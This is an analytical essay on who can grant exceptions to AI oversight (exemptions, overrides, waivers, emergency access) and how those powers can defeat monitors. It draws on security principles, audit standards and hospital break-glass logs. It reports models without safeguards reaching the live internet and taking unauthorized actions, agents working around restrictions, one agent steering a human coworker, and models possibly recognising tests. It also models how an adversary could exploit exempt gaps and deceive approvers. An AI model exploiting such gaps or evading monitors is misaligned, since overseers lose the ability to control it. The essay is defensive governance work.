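# Who can grant exceptions to AI oversight, and how to keep that power from defeating it

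## What counts as an exception, and who can grant one

Companies that build advanced AI systems oversee them in several layers. Programs monitor what a system does and flag or block suspicious actions, staff investigate the flags, and company policy or the law requires tests and audits. Almost all such arrangements also allow some people to make exceptions. They can exempt a user from monitoring, let a blocked action go ahead, open a restricted account in a crisis, or waive a required test.

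An exception is any permitted departure from an oversight rule. The approver is the person or body that can grant one, and the requester is the person or AI system that asks for it or benefits from it. Even well-run companies need exceptions, because monitors raise false alarms, a standard test may not fit an unusual model, and systems break at night when the people who normally approve things are asleep. But anyone who can grant exceptions can also, by mistake or on purpose, switch off the protection the rule was meant to provide.

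### One request, followed through

In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer at an AI developer wants an agent to try several hundred variants of a data-processing job between Friday evening and Monday morning. An agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task by itself, editing files and running commands. Hers runs under a monitor, which is a person or program that watches an AI system's activity and can flag or block it. This monitor is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, and it works much like one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built for its testing environments in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.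 A false alarm on a weekday delays the engineer by ten minutes, but one at two on Saturday morning may halt the work for the rest of the weekend. She therefore asks to run the agent without the blocking monitor until Monday.

Her request would still leave the agent with some monitoring. Developers also use offline monitors, which read the record of an agent's work afterwards and cannot stop anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this "asynchronous monitoring" separately from "blocking interventions". With only the offline monitor running, someone may learn on Sunday of a harmful command that ran on Saturday. That delay is probably tolerable if the agent can only write to scratch files, but much less so if it can delete other people's work.

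The request next reaches an approval step. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls such a step a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access. According to the paper, this discourages abuse by making room for human judgment. If the approver agrees, someone with a privileged account (one that can change settings, permissions or records that other accounts cannot) turns the blocking monitor off for this agent. The change goes into an audit log, a record of who did what and when, which the company keeps for later review.

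On paper, that takes three people. At a small company, or late on a Friday, it may take only one, because the engineer may hold the privileged account herself and not need anyone's approval. She may also be able to edit the log. Saltzer and Schroeder were already wary of relying on records instead of prevention. They noted that a thief who forces open a flimsy file cabinet leaves damage that its owner will see, but a clever attacker can undo the traces of tampering that a computer stores.

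### Four kinds of exception

The engineer has asked for an exemption, which is a standing exception for a person, an account or a type of work. While it is in force, nobody decides separately on each act it covers. If the agent runs nine thousand commands over the weekend, one decision on Friday lets all of them past the blocking monitor.

There are other kinds of exception. An override is a decision to proceed in one case although a monitor or a rule calls for a stop. For example, the monitor might stop one command on Saturday, and the engineer on call might look at it and let it through. A waiver is a formal decision that a required test, safeguard or audit need not be met. If company policy requires a containment test before any agent runs unattended for more than a day, the head of safety might sign a statement that this agent can go without one. Emergency access is access that a person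 may open at once and must justify afterwards. If the agent starts filling the company's storage on Saturday night, the engineer on call might use it to take over an administrator's account without waiting for anyone and shut the job down. Security staff also call it break-glass access, after fire alarms kept behind glass. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to enter and which the people inside may use only in an emergency.

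Four questions separate the kinds.

| | One case or a class? | Decision before or after the act? | Does it expire? | Does it leave a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A class: everything the person, account or type of work does | Before | Only if someone sets an end date | One entry for the grant, often nothing for the acts under it |
| Override | One case | After the alarm, before the act goes ahead | With the case | Only if the tool demands a name and a reason |
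| Waiver | One requirement, for a named model, project or period | Before; the test or audit then never happens | When the named project or period ends, if the waiver names one | Yes, since a written decision is what makes it formal |
| Emergency access | One incident, though it may open many systems | After: the person acts, then justifies | Within hours, in a sound design | It must, because the later review has little else to go on |

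A decision can belong to two rows at once. If policy requires a blocking monitor on every agent, the engineer needs both a waiver of that requirement and an exemption in the software, and one can end while the other stays in effect. The waiver lapses on Monday because its text gives Monday as the last day, but the exemption is a line in a settings file and stays in effect unless somebody wrote an end date into it or remembers to delete it.

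An adequate record of an exception needs more than a log entry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates oversight, which determines whether an agent may proceed or must stop, from governance, which determines who authorized the act, what record makes it open to review, who may question it, and what repair is still possible. A log line showing that an account switched off a monitor at 18:04 contains very little of the information needed for governance. It gives no reason and may not name the person who made the decision.

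### Cases that strain the definitions

It seems best to treat dismissing an alert as a false positive as an override if the dismissal lets the flagged activity continue, whether or not the reviewer was right. The reviewer may not see this as an exception, since the rule tells staff to act only on real alarms, but the activity still continues because one person decided that it could. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and that the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the activity is already over, the dismissal doesn't permit anything, though it may close the only inquiry into what happened. A reviewer who mutes that whole type of alert has created an exemption.

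Whether a forgotten configuration flag counts as an exemption depends on its history, which the company may have lost. If somebody turned a monitor off for a repair and never turned it back on, the company has an exemption without an end date. If the monitor never covered that traffic because nobody thought of it, "gap" is the better word, since nobody permitted anything. A gap becomes an exemption once someone who could close it learns of it and leaves it open. Either way, the traffic goes unmonitored. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for eleven months of contractor traffic.

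Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults explains why such exceptions last. It holds that a system should refuse access unless something specifically permits it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person complains. When a system instead lists what to refuse, a mistake tends to let something through, and nobody notices in normal use. A list of agents that the monitor should skip has the same weakness, because an entry that should have been removed months ago causes no one any trouble.

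A company that loosens a rule because a particular model is about to break it has in effect granted a waiver, and one that covers every later model and has no end date. Strictly, this is not an exception, since the old rule no longer exists to depart from. The *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. A changed threshold is not evidence that anyone changed it for a pending case. Still, the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that rules nobody could ever loosen would have to be lax from the start, but he wants a much higher bar for changes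 made in response to a pending event. A workable test, then, is to count a rule change as a waiver if a case was waiting on the outcome.

The last hard case is an executive who phones on Saturday and tells the engineer on call to let the agent run. The order could be an override or an exemption, depending on what the executive meant by "run". If company rules give executives no such power, the order is a breach of the rule by a senior person rather than an override or exemption, because nobody with authority permitted the departure. The case is awkward because the engineer carries out the order from her own account, so the log shows her name, and a reviewer on Monday will take her for the approver.

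### Who holds the power in practice

A company's policy may name two or three approvers, but more people can usually bring about an exception, because anyone whose account can change the relevant setting can do so. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permission, whether he can change who may change it, and so on.

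System administrators are usually near the top of that chain. They maintain the monitors and logs, so they can often suspend either without asking, regardless of policy. This is one reason for developers to reduce the number of administrator accounts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

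On-call staff and alert reviewers have a narrower power but use it far more often. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts that reached people. In each review, someone decides whether to act on the alert.

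Safety leads decide fewer, larger questions, such as whether a new model is ready for employees to use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model inside the company may run with different safeguards and permissions from the public version. They proposed tiers of access based on need, which an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would enforce.

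Executives and the company's board have authority over the safety staff. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, maps the parties to oversight and the boundaries of privilege between them. One party is the "superior", meaning any part of the organisation with more authority than the oversight system, such as its management. The superior receives reports and gives instructions. The map also includes an outside advisory board, which supplies only guidelines. On this map, an executive can suspend a monitor without a password by instructing the people who run it.

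Outside organisations hold more of this power than an organisation chart suggests. Developers give some evaluators models with reduced safeguards (classifiers, monitors and access limits, as distinct from the model's own training), because a test of hacking ability means little if a classifier blocks the hacking. The developer grants that exception, but the evaluator controls the remaining barriers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that their hacking ability could be tested, and an outside party's test environment had been left open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

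Governments can both receive exceptions and grant them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received one when it tested Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The model was deliberately given internet access in that test, and it took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Governments also act as approvers whenever they make oversight a legal duty. The European AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so whoever decides which systems count as high-risk also decides who is exempt from the duty.

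Software is the newest approver. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users grew fatigued and stopped paying close attention to what they approved. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that exempted some commands from approval, and 5% allowed any command. Under the new default, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place and the broadest standing rules are suspended. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions return to the user.

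A classifier that passes a routine command is applying a rule, so it grants no exception. Exceptions come from whoever can choose a looser mode, and *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes several parties who influence that choice. A user can pick the mode for a session, a project's settings can supply a default, an organisation's administrators can forbid automatic review, and Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers. Two features limit all of them somewhat. If the server's check returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses the action, following the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. A rule that forbids an action outright also holds in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts.

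### Which principles an exception suspends

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, and an exception can put three of them out of action.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents and misuse. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This principle expressly covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to ask for exceptions. Separation of privilege means that a lock should need two keys, which different people can hold so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Organisations apply the same idea to staff as separation of duties, which bars the person who requests something from also approving it. Multi-party approval is a stricter form, in which an action needs the consent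 of at least *k* of *n* named people.

The engineer's exemption partly suspends complete mediation. The computer still checks whether her agent may open a given file, but nothing checks beforehand whether the action is sensible. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An exemption does this by using Friday's "yes" in place of thousands of separate decisions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the system should instead decide on each call an agent makes to an outside tool, at the moment of the call. They also ask whose authority the agent is using. The engineer's agent may start helper agents, and her exemption may pass to all of them unless someone has decided whether it should. They write that in a well-formed system, authority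 only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next.

An override can suspend separation of privilege, if the person whose work the monitor stopped can also restart it. It doesn't suspend mediation, because the check still took place and produced a result. Emergency access suspends both separation of privilege and least privilege, because one person alone takes on more authority than her job normally carries, though the system can still check and log each use of that authority. Waivers fit the 1975 principles poorly. Those principles concern access to information, whereas a waiver removes a test or an audit, and with it evidence that someone would have used to decide how much access was safe.

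An exception can still be justified. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, and a reason to review the design until someone has accounted for the trouble or shown it to be unimportant. But least privilege applies to approvers as much as to agents. An administrator who can exempt any agent on any day has more power than almost any day's work requires, and keeps it even in months when nobody requests an exemption.

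An exception may also have to be revoked. Suppose that on Saturday a safety lead discovers that the engineer's agent can reach customer data, and cancels the exemption. If the agent reads its settings only at the start of a session, it keeps running without the blocking monitor until Monday. If the change takes effect at once, the monitor may halt the job halfway through rewriting a file. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same dilemma in revoking access to a file while someone is using it, since letting the user finish may be unacceptable and cutting the user off may be severely disruptive. The approver has to choose between delayed and immediate revocation on Friday, while the choice can still be built into the settings.

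## The argument that exceptions set the limit on how safe a system is

The engineer's exemption covers one agent for one weekend, perhaps a thousandth of the work that agents do at her company that month. It is tempting to conclude that the company gives up about a thousandth of its protection. But a simple argument suggests that it could give up much more:

1. Any oversight scheme that people can work under has exceptions.
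2. Protection is weaker, or absent, wherever an exception applies.
3. A capable adversary, human or AI, will look for those places.
4. A few people control the way in, and an adversary can deceive, pressure or corrupt them.

If all of this is true, a scheme can't be much stronger than its process for granting exceptions, and a company that spends its whole safety budget on a better monitor is wasting most of the money. How far this holds depends on assumptions that are easier to see with numbers.

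### What the arithmetic shows

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misconduct in the work it covers, and 2% of all work is exempt. If misconduct occurs at random across the company's work, 98% of it happens under the monitor, which catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of the total. That is 1.9 percentage points less than it would catch with no exemption. If all the misconduct happens in exempt work, the monitor catches none of it.

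Most real cases would lie in between. Let *q* be the share of misconduct that falls in exempt work, *m* the share that the monitor catches where it runs, and *r* the share of misconduct in exempt work that other protections catch. The company catches *m*(1 − *q*) + *rq* of all misconduct.

| Share of misconduct in exempt work (*q*) | Monitor catches 95%, no other protection | Monitor catches 99%, no other protection | Monitor catches 95%, other protection catches 60% in exempt work |
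|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (random) | 93.1% | 97.0% | 94.3% |
| 25% | 71.3% | 74.3% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

When half the misconduct is in exempt work, raising the monitor's detection rate from 95% to 99% catches two percentage points more of all misconduct, while bringing half of the exempt misconduct back under the old monitor catches almost twenty-four more. The amount of exempt work matters only in the first row. Once an adversary can choose where to act, exempting 0.2% of work instead of 2% makes little difference, as long as the exempt part is still big enough for what the adversary wants to do.

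An adversary who isn't already exempt has to obtain an exception to avoid the monitor. Suppose that each improper request succeeds with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of fifty requests succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and thirty-five requests are enough for better than even odds. Suppose also that an adversary who gets an exception is never caught, and that one who fails fifty times goes ahead anyway under the monitor. The company then catches about 35% of these adversaries with its 95% monitor. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 36%, because the other 64% would have exceptions.

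The 64% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the 2% error rate arises because one approver in fifty agrees to anything and the other forty-nine refuse every improper request, a requester who must keep returning to one randomly assigned approver still has only a 2% chance of success after fifty attempts, while a requester who can try all fifty approvers is certain to succeed. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless we also know whether requesters can try several approvers.

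The calculation also assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the requester. If one refusal in ten leads to an investigation that ends the attempts, the chance of succeeding first is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098), about 17%, however many requests the adversary had planned. Fifty improper requests from one employee would probably attract attention even without a formal rule, but the same number from a large group of agents, spread across several reviewers' queues, might look like ordinary traffic.

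### How well the premises hold up

Engineers have built some systems in which nobody has privileged access, not even the operator's administrators, so it is false that every usable scheme has exceptions. The claim is more plausible for AI development, because developers sometimes need a model to do exactly what its safeguards prevent. Anthropic came close to abolishing one such exception in the summer of 2026, when it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. By the end of August it had resumed them, still with reduced safeguards but under stricter conditions. It asked evaluators to run models by default in an isolated environment without internet access, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and use a monitor that ends any run that goes outside its stated scope.

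Abolishing exceptions can also make a system less safe. Suppose the company ends all exemptions, and the people who relied on them find the monitor so obstructive that they move 5% of the company's work to personal accounts and unapproved tools. The catch rate for randomly distributed misconduct falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which is worse than the 93.1% that the company had with its official exemption. The company also no longer has a list of the unmonitored work. On these numbers, a formal exemption raises the catch rate whenever it covers less work than people would otherwise move out of the monitor's reach.

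The size of that leak will vary between workplaces, but the Claude Code users who stopped paying attention to permission prompts give some reason to expect one. Leaks can also happen by accident rather than through impatience, and Anthropic is building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These are good reasons to have exceptions, but not to grant them carelessly, since an adversary can use an approved gap as easily as an unapproved one.

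The claim that protection is weaker under an exception seems almost true by definition, and the incidents of 2026 appear to confirm it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported four cases in which models without cyber safeguards had reached the open internet, all of which Anthropic traced to evaluations built by one outside partner. The missing safeguards don't fully explain these cases. According to Anthropic, cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour anyway, because they reward persistence and working around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

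That confound strengthens the argument in one respect. The safeguards were off because the work was dangerous, and companies tend to grant exemptions for the kind of work in which a monitor would raise the most alarms. The share of misconduct in exempt work can therefore be far above 2% even if no adversary looks for a gap.

Exempt work may still have other protection, as in the last column of the table, and then the worst case is 60% rather than zero. A company gets that benefit only if the other protection still works when the monitor is off. In the July incidents it didn't, because the test environment itself was misconfigured.

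Exempt work is sometimes too limited to do much harm. Anthropic made roughly this argument about the contractor conversations that ran without bioweapon classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other, unknown gaps had become more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The calculation assumes the exempt share is known to be 2%, but a real company may not know its share.

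Ditz and colleagues expect foreign governments and criminals seeking ransom to target human oversight as it becomes more common, and there is little reason to doubt that they would look for its weakest point. It is less clear whether AI systems would. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that a model with authorised access to networks and documents should count as an insider, like an employee with the same access. They point out that the usual American definitions of insider risk cover unwitting harm. They also accept that models which misbehave in adversarial tests won't necessarily do so in deployment.

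Present models may rarely seek out gaps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs), and no long-term strategic deception. This is real evidence against the premise, but it is weaker than it looks. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost a hundred attempts per million completions. More importantly, a monitor only counts attempts in the work it covers, so the figure can't rule out a higher rate in exempt work.

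Anthropic has also argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to pursue a hidden aim without leaving signs. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says that this is probably true for now, but that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognise as tests.

The argument does not require a scheming model, however. Anthropic observed that agents often look for another way to finish when a task turns out to be impossible. Such an agent will sometimes end up in a gap in oversight because the gap is on the way to its goal, even if it isn't trying to escape oversight. This is probably the most defensible version of the premise for the models of 2026. It implies that the share of misconduct that occurs in exempt work is higher than chance but well below 100%.

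Ditz and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight that show how people who approve exceptions can fail. Overseers need to understand the AI system and the consequences of intervening, have the power to intervene, control their own actions, and have the right intentions. Deception undermines approvers' understanding, coercion takes away control over their actions, and bribery changes their intentions. An approver can have full technical power and still make the wrong decision. The pressure may also come from the requester, and Anthropic has published case studies of misaligned agents whose behaviour included steering a human coworker.

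### Stopping an AI and freeing it from checks

A natural reply is that human override is a safeguard, because automated systems make mistakes and someone has to be able to overrule them. If a company responds to the argument by taking that power away from people, it may end up with a faulty system that nobody can correct.

This reply treats two different powers as one. The first is the power to stop an AI system by shutting it down, correcting its output or taking over the task by hand. The second is the power to exempt the system from checks, either by letting it continue despite a monitor's signal to stop or by turning the monitor off. People call both "override", but the argument about exceptions concerns only the second.

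Wrongly stopping the engineer's agent wastes a weekend of computing, but wrongly freeing it may allow harm that nobody can undo. For most development work, then, a company can give many people the power to stop an agent and very few the power to free one. In other settings a false stop could itself cause a disaster, for example if the AI system is running a power grid.

If five people each have a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous run, and any of them can stop it, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If any of the five can also release an agent, and an adversary has a 2% chance of deceiving each of them, the chance of an improper release is almost 10%. Adding people makes it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous run, but also that someone will be deceived into releasing an agent.

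For a single agent, it is fairly easy to separate the power to stop it from the power to free it from oversight. A command that ends the agent's task needs no permission to change the monitor's settings. Administrator accounts usually have both permissions for convenience. The on-call engineer who opened an administrator's account on Saturday to shut down a runaway job could also have used it to turn off the monitor. With a separate stop command, she would not have needed that account. Only people who can free an agent from oversight should be able to restart it, because otherwise the person whose agent was stopped can just start it again.

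The problem is harder when the faulty system is the monitor. Many monitors are AI models, and stopping one leaves every agent it watches unmonitored. A company can prevent this by making agents halt whenever the monitor gives no answer, as Claude Code does when its server check returns no verdict. But then a broken monitor halts all the work, and before long someone will ask for the power to run agents without it.

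A monitor may also block an urgent action, such as an agent's attempt to restore a backup during an outage. The power to stop the agent doesn't help then, but the engineer can restore the backup herself, which corrects the monitor's mistake without freeing the agent. This works only if people can do the agent's job in the time available, and for large or fast tasks they increasingly can't. So separating the power to stop an AI from the power to free it can greatly reduce the number of people who need the power to free it, but probably not to zero.

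An exception can also destroy the power to stop an agent, if it gives the agent enough access. Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI system which gained privileges similar to its overseers' could cancel their interventions. A company therefore can't rely on the stop button to make up for lax approvals.

### How auditors treat the same power

Financial auditors face a similar problem with company managers. Managers set up the controls over a company's accounts, such as a rule that one employee enters a payment and another approves it, and they can often set those controls aside. Auditors call this "management override of controls". The term covers any way managers get around the controls, not just overriding a single alarm.

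The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) recently revised ISA 240, the international standard on fraud. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), explains that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, because managers can often override the controls designed to prevent similar frauds by others. Auditors must therefore treat override as a fraud risk in every audit, whatever they think of the particular company. The level of risk varies, but it is "present in all entities". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, has a similar rule. Under its *AS 2110*, the fraud risks that an auditor identifies should always include management override.

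Auditors can take this position without accusing anybody, because the risk comes from what managers are able to do. They don't have to judge whether the managers are honest, which would be hard. A developer could treat its safety leads and administrators the same way.

The standards then prescribe tests, which auditors must carry out however low they think the risk is. The most detailed test covers journal entries, the records that change the balances of a company's accounts. The auditor asks the people who prepare the accounts about inappropriate or unusual entries, obtains evidence that the list of entries is complete, examines a selection from the end of the reporting period, and considers whether to test entries from the rest of the year. The list must be complete because an auditor who samples from it can't find an entry that managers left out. The equivalent for an AI developer would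 be to compare its register of exemptions with the monitor's live settings.

According to PCAOB's *AS 2401*, suspicious accounting entries often involve seldom-used accounts, come from people who don't normally make entries, appear at the end of the period with little explanation, or contain round numbers. The standard also advises auditors to consider giving extra attention to entries outside the normal course of business, because the company's usual controls may not apply to them. Exceptions to AI oversight raise the same concern about weaker protection.

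Auditors also test estimates, such as how much an asset has lost in value, because these depend on managers' judgment and managers can bias them. The auditor compares last year's estimates with what happened and looks for errors that lean in one direction. A safety lead's waivers could be checked the same way, since each one rests on a prediction that skipping a test would do no harm. Auditors must also ask whether large, unusual transactions have a real business purpose, and under the American standard they check whether the company followed its own procedures in approving them. ISA 240 also requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, so that managers can't prepare for them.

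IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. According to the standard, the changes clarify auditors' responsibilities, put more emphasis on fraud when they assess risks, and make their reports on publicly traded companies more transparent. One of its observations about small companies also fits small AI developers well. Requiring one manager to authorise everything can make up for weak controls and reduce fraud by employees, but it also gives that manager a good opportunity to override controls.

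Auditors don't always run these tests properly. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) lists common failures found by PCAOB staff. Some auditors hadn't checked that the list of entries was complete, and some hadn't tested any of the entries that met their own criteria for possible fraud. The US SEC's statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* also mentions insufficient testing of journal entries. Even a well-run test can fail if several people collude, because they can supply consistent false evidence. Auditors also mostly look at the past. A company can correct a false balance sheet a year later, but it may be unable to undo what an agent freed from oversight did.

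AI developers have barely begun to do anything similar. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors who report directly to the board should examine override controls, the gates a model must pass before release, and the channels staff use to raise concerns. It expects such audits to cost less than tests of the models and to stay valid for longer, because a company's decision rules change more slowly than its models. When it was written, it found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered such organisational controls.

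## Emergency access that is opened first and reviewed afterwards

For at least twenty years, hospitals have let clinicians open patient records in emergencies and account for it afterwards. The hospitals' logs are good evidence of how often people use such access, what reasons they give and how much of it anyone checks.

### From the sealed password to the review

Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, describe the traditional procedure in four stages. An organisation creates emergency accounts in advance, puts the credentials where people can reach them in time, monitors their use, and cleans up afterwards. Suppose that an AI developer's login service fails on Saturday night, and the engineer on call can't get into any administrator's account. In more detail, the steps would be roughly these:

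1. Weeks earlier, the company creates an emergency account, decides what it may do, and seals its password or hardware key in a safe. (Some software has no separate account and lets a user declare an emergency on screen.)
2. The engineer opens the safe and states a reason, ideally with the number of the incident.
3. The system immediately alerts other people, such as the security team.
4. The account lets her do what the emergency requires and, in a good design, little else.
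5. The system records each action in a log that the account can't edit.
6. When the emergency ends or a time limit runs out, someone closes the session and withdraws her access.
7. The company replaces the password, since she has now seen it.
8. Someone else reads the reason and the log, and decides whether the emergency was real and whether her actions fitted it.

The University of British Columbia's security standard *Privileged Account Management* requires emergency access to last the shortest time necessary and have an incident number. The log must identify the person who used the access, and the password must be changed afterwards.

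In its guidance for the login service Entra ID, Microsoft advises against tying an emergency account to any one employee, so that several administrators can use it. The log then shows what the account did but not who was using it, so the company needs the incident ticket or a record kept at the safe to identify the person. Microsoft also accepts individual emergency accounts, which make people more accountable.

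Ending the access is harder too. Microsoft recommends that the account's administrator role stay permanently active and that its credential never expire, because anything that needs renewing may have lapsed by the time of an emergency. So if the credential is a password, only step 7 ends the engineer's access. If the company forgets that step, she keeps an administrator's password indefinitely.

### The case for opening first

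Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complains that designers of security systems rarely consider the risks of refusing access. His alternative, "optimistic" security, assumes that people have a legitimate reason for what they do, and relies on audit and recovery when they don't. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs.

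Suppose that one emergency request in 500 is abusive, that an approver would stop every abusive one, and that waiting for approval costs each honest user $500. Opening access first then saves 499 × $500, or about $250,000, for each abusive request it lets through. This is worthwhile if the damage that remains after recovery is less than that. Deleting a file does little damage if the company has a backup, but no recovery can undo the copying of a secret file.

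Brucker and Petritsch worked out how software could offer such access without a master account in a safe, which somebody might lose or steal. They start from the ordinary policy, *p*reg, which says who may do what. One policy refines another, written *p* ⊑ *p′*, if *p′* allows everything that *p* allows. An emergency level is any policy that allows all that the ordinary one does and something more, so the set of possible levels is

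L = { *p* : *p*reg ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *p*reg }.

The levels are inactive until someone turns them on, and a separate policy determines who may do that. The software checks each request against the ordinary policy first, then against the active emergency levels, starting with those closest to the ordinary policy. It applies the first one that allows the request, so the user departs from the normal rules no further than necessary. In the paper's example, only the patient who owns a medical record can normally change it. A low emergency level lets every user read the record, but still only the patient can change it.

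A level can carry obligations, such as detailed logging or a screen on which the user confirms the override and gives a reason. The screen should tell users what they aren't normally permitted to do, why, and what could go wrong. If the software can't fulfil an obligation, it must refuse access. This rule guarantees a record, but an outage that takes down the log also blocks emergency access. A company that adopts the rule therefore needs a second log that doesn't depend on the first.

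### Rules, and the problem of the login checks

American rules permit emergency access and sometimes require it. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes an "audited override" of automated access controls. Each organisation defines the conditions for using it and the roles that may do so. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information in an emergency. Both leave most of the design to the organisation.

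Microsoft gives more specific guidance, recommending at least two emergency accounts, with credentials in fireproof safes in separate places and an alert at every sign-in. After each use, a review team determines whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, then checks the actions against the log. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, gives similar advice in *Privileged Access Management* (2025) and suggests splitting a password between two safes, which can also keep any one person from using it alone.

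The guidance also tells organisations to exempt emergency accounts from some of their normal login checks, even though these are their most powerful accounts. Otherwise, a failure that locks out the other administrators could lock out the emergency accounts too. Most companies use multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, and many also block unfamiliar devices. A phone network outage can then lock out every administrator at once. Microsoft also describes a case in which every administrator must get approval before using the role, but the only people who can approve are other administrators waiting for approval.

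But such an exclusion is an exemption, and it lasts all year even though it may be needed for only a few hours. GCSB's compromise is to exclude emergency accounts from the system's general MFA policy and protect them separately, for example with hardware keys in safes. Microsoft began enforcing MFA for its main administration portals in October 2024, and emergency accounts can't opt out. Yet its workshop guidance, *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, advises leaving at least one account outside all MFA requirements. A company that follows this advice may find in a crisis that the password in the safe is no longer enough to open the portal, a problem that a drill would reveal in time.

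### What hospital logs show

Care is often unpredictable, so a hospital can't list in advance everyone who will need a given patient's record. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. They found that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, about 45% of users had used exceptions, and about half of 100,000 patient records had been opened that way. Røstad and Edsberg also judged that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were ready-made or uninformative.

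Portuguese law allows only a predefined group of specialists to read genetic reports, but until 2009 the software at a hospital in Porto didn't enforce this, and people outside the group made 842 of 1,001 recorded accesses. In May 2009 the hospital began showing them a screen that cited the law, warned of consequences and required a reason. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the group from then until the end of 2012. In 45% of them the user stopped at the warning.

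It is unclear how many people the screen deterred, because 93% of those who stopped closed the browser, and the researchers didn't know why. Some may have thought the screen was an error. The other 3,071 attempts went ahead, while authorised specialists made 567 accesses. People outside that group therefore still made 84% of all completed accesses, the same share as before the screen existed.

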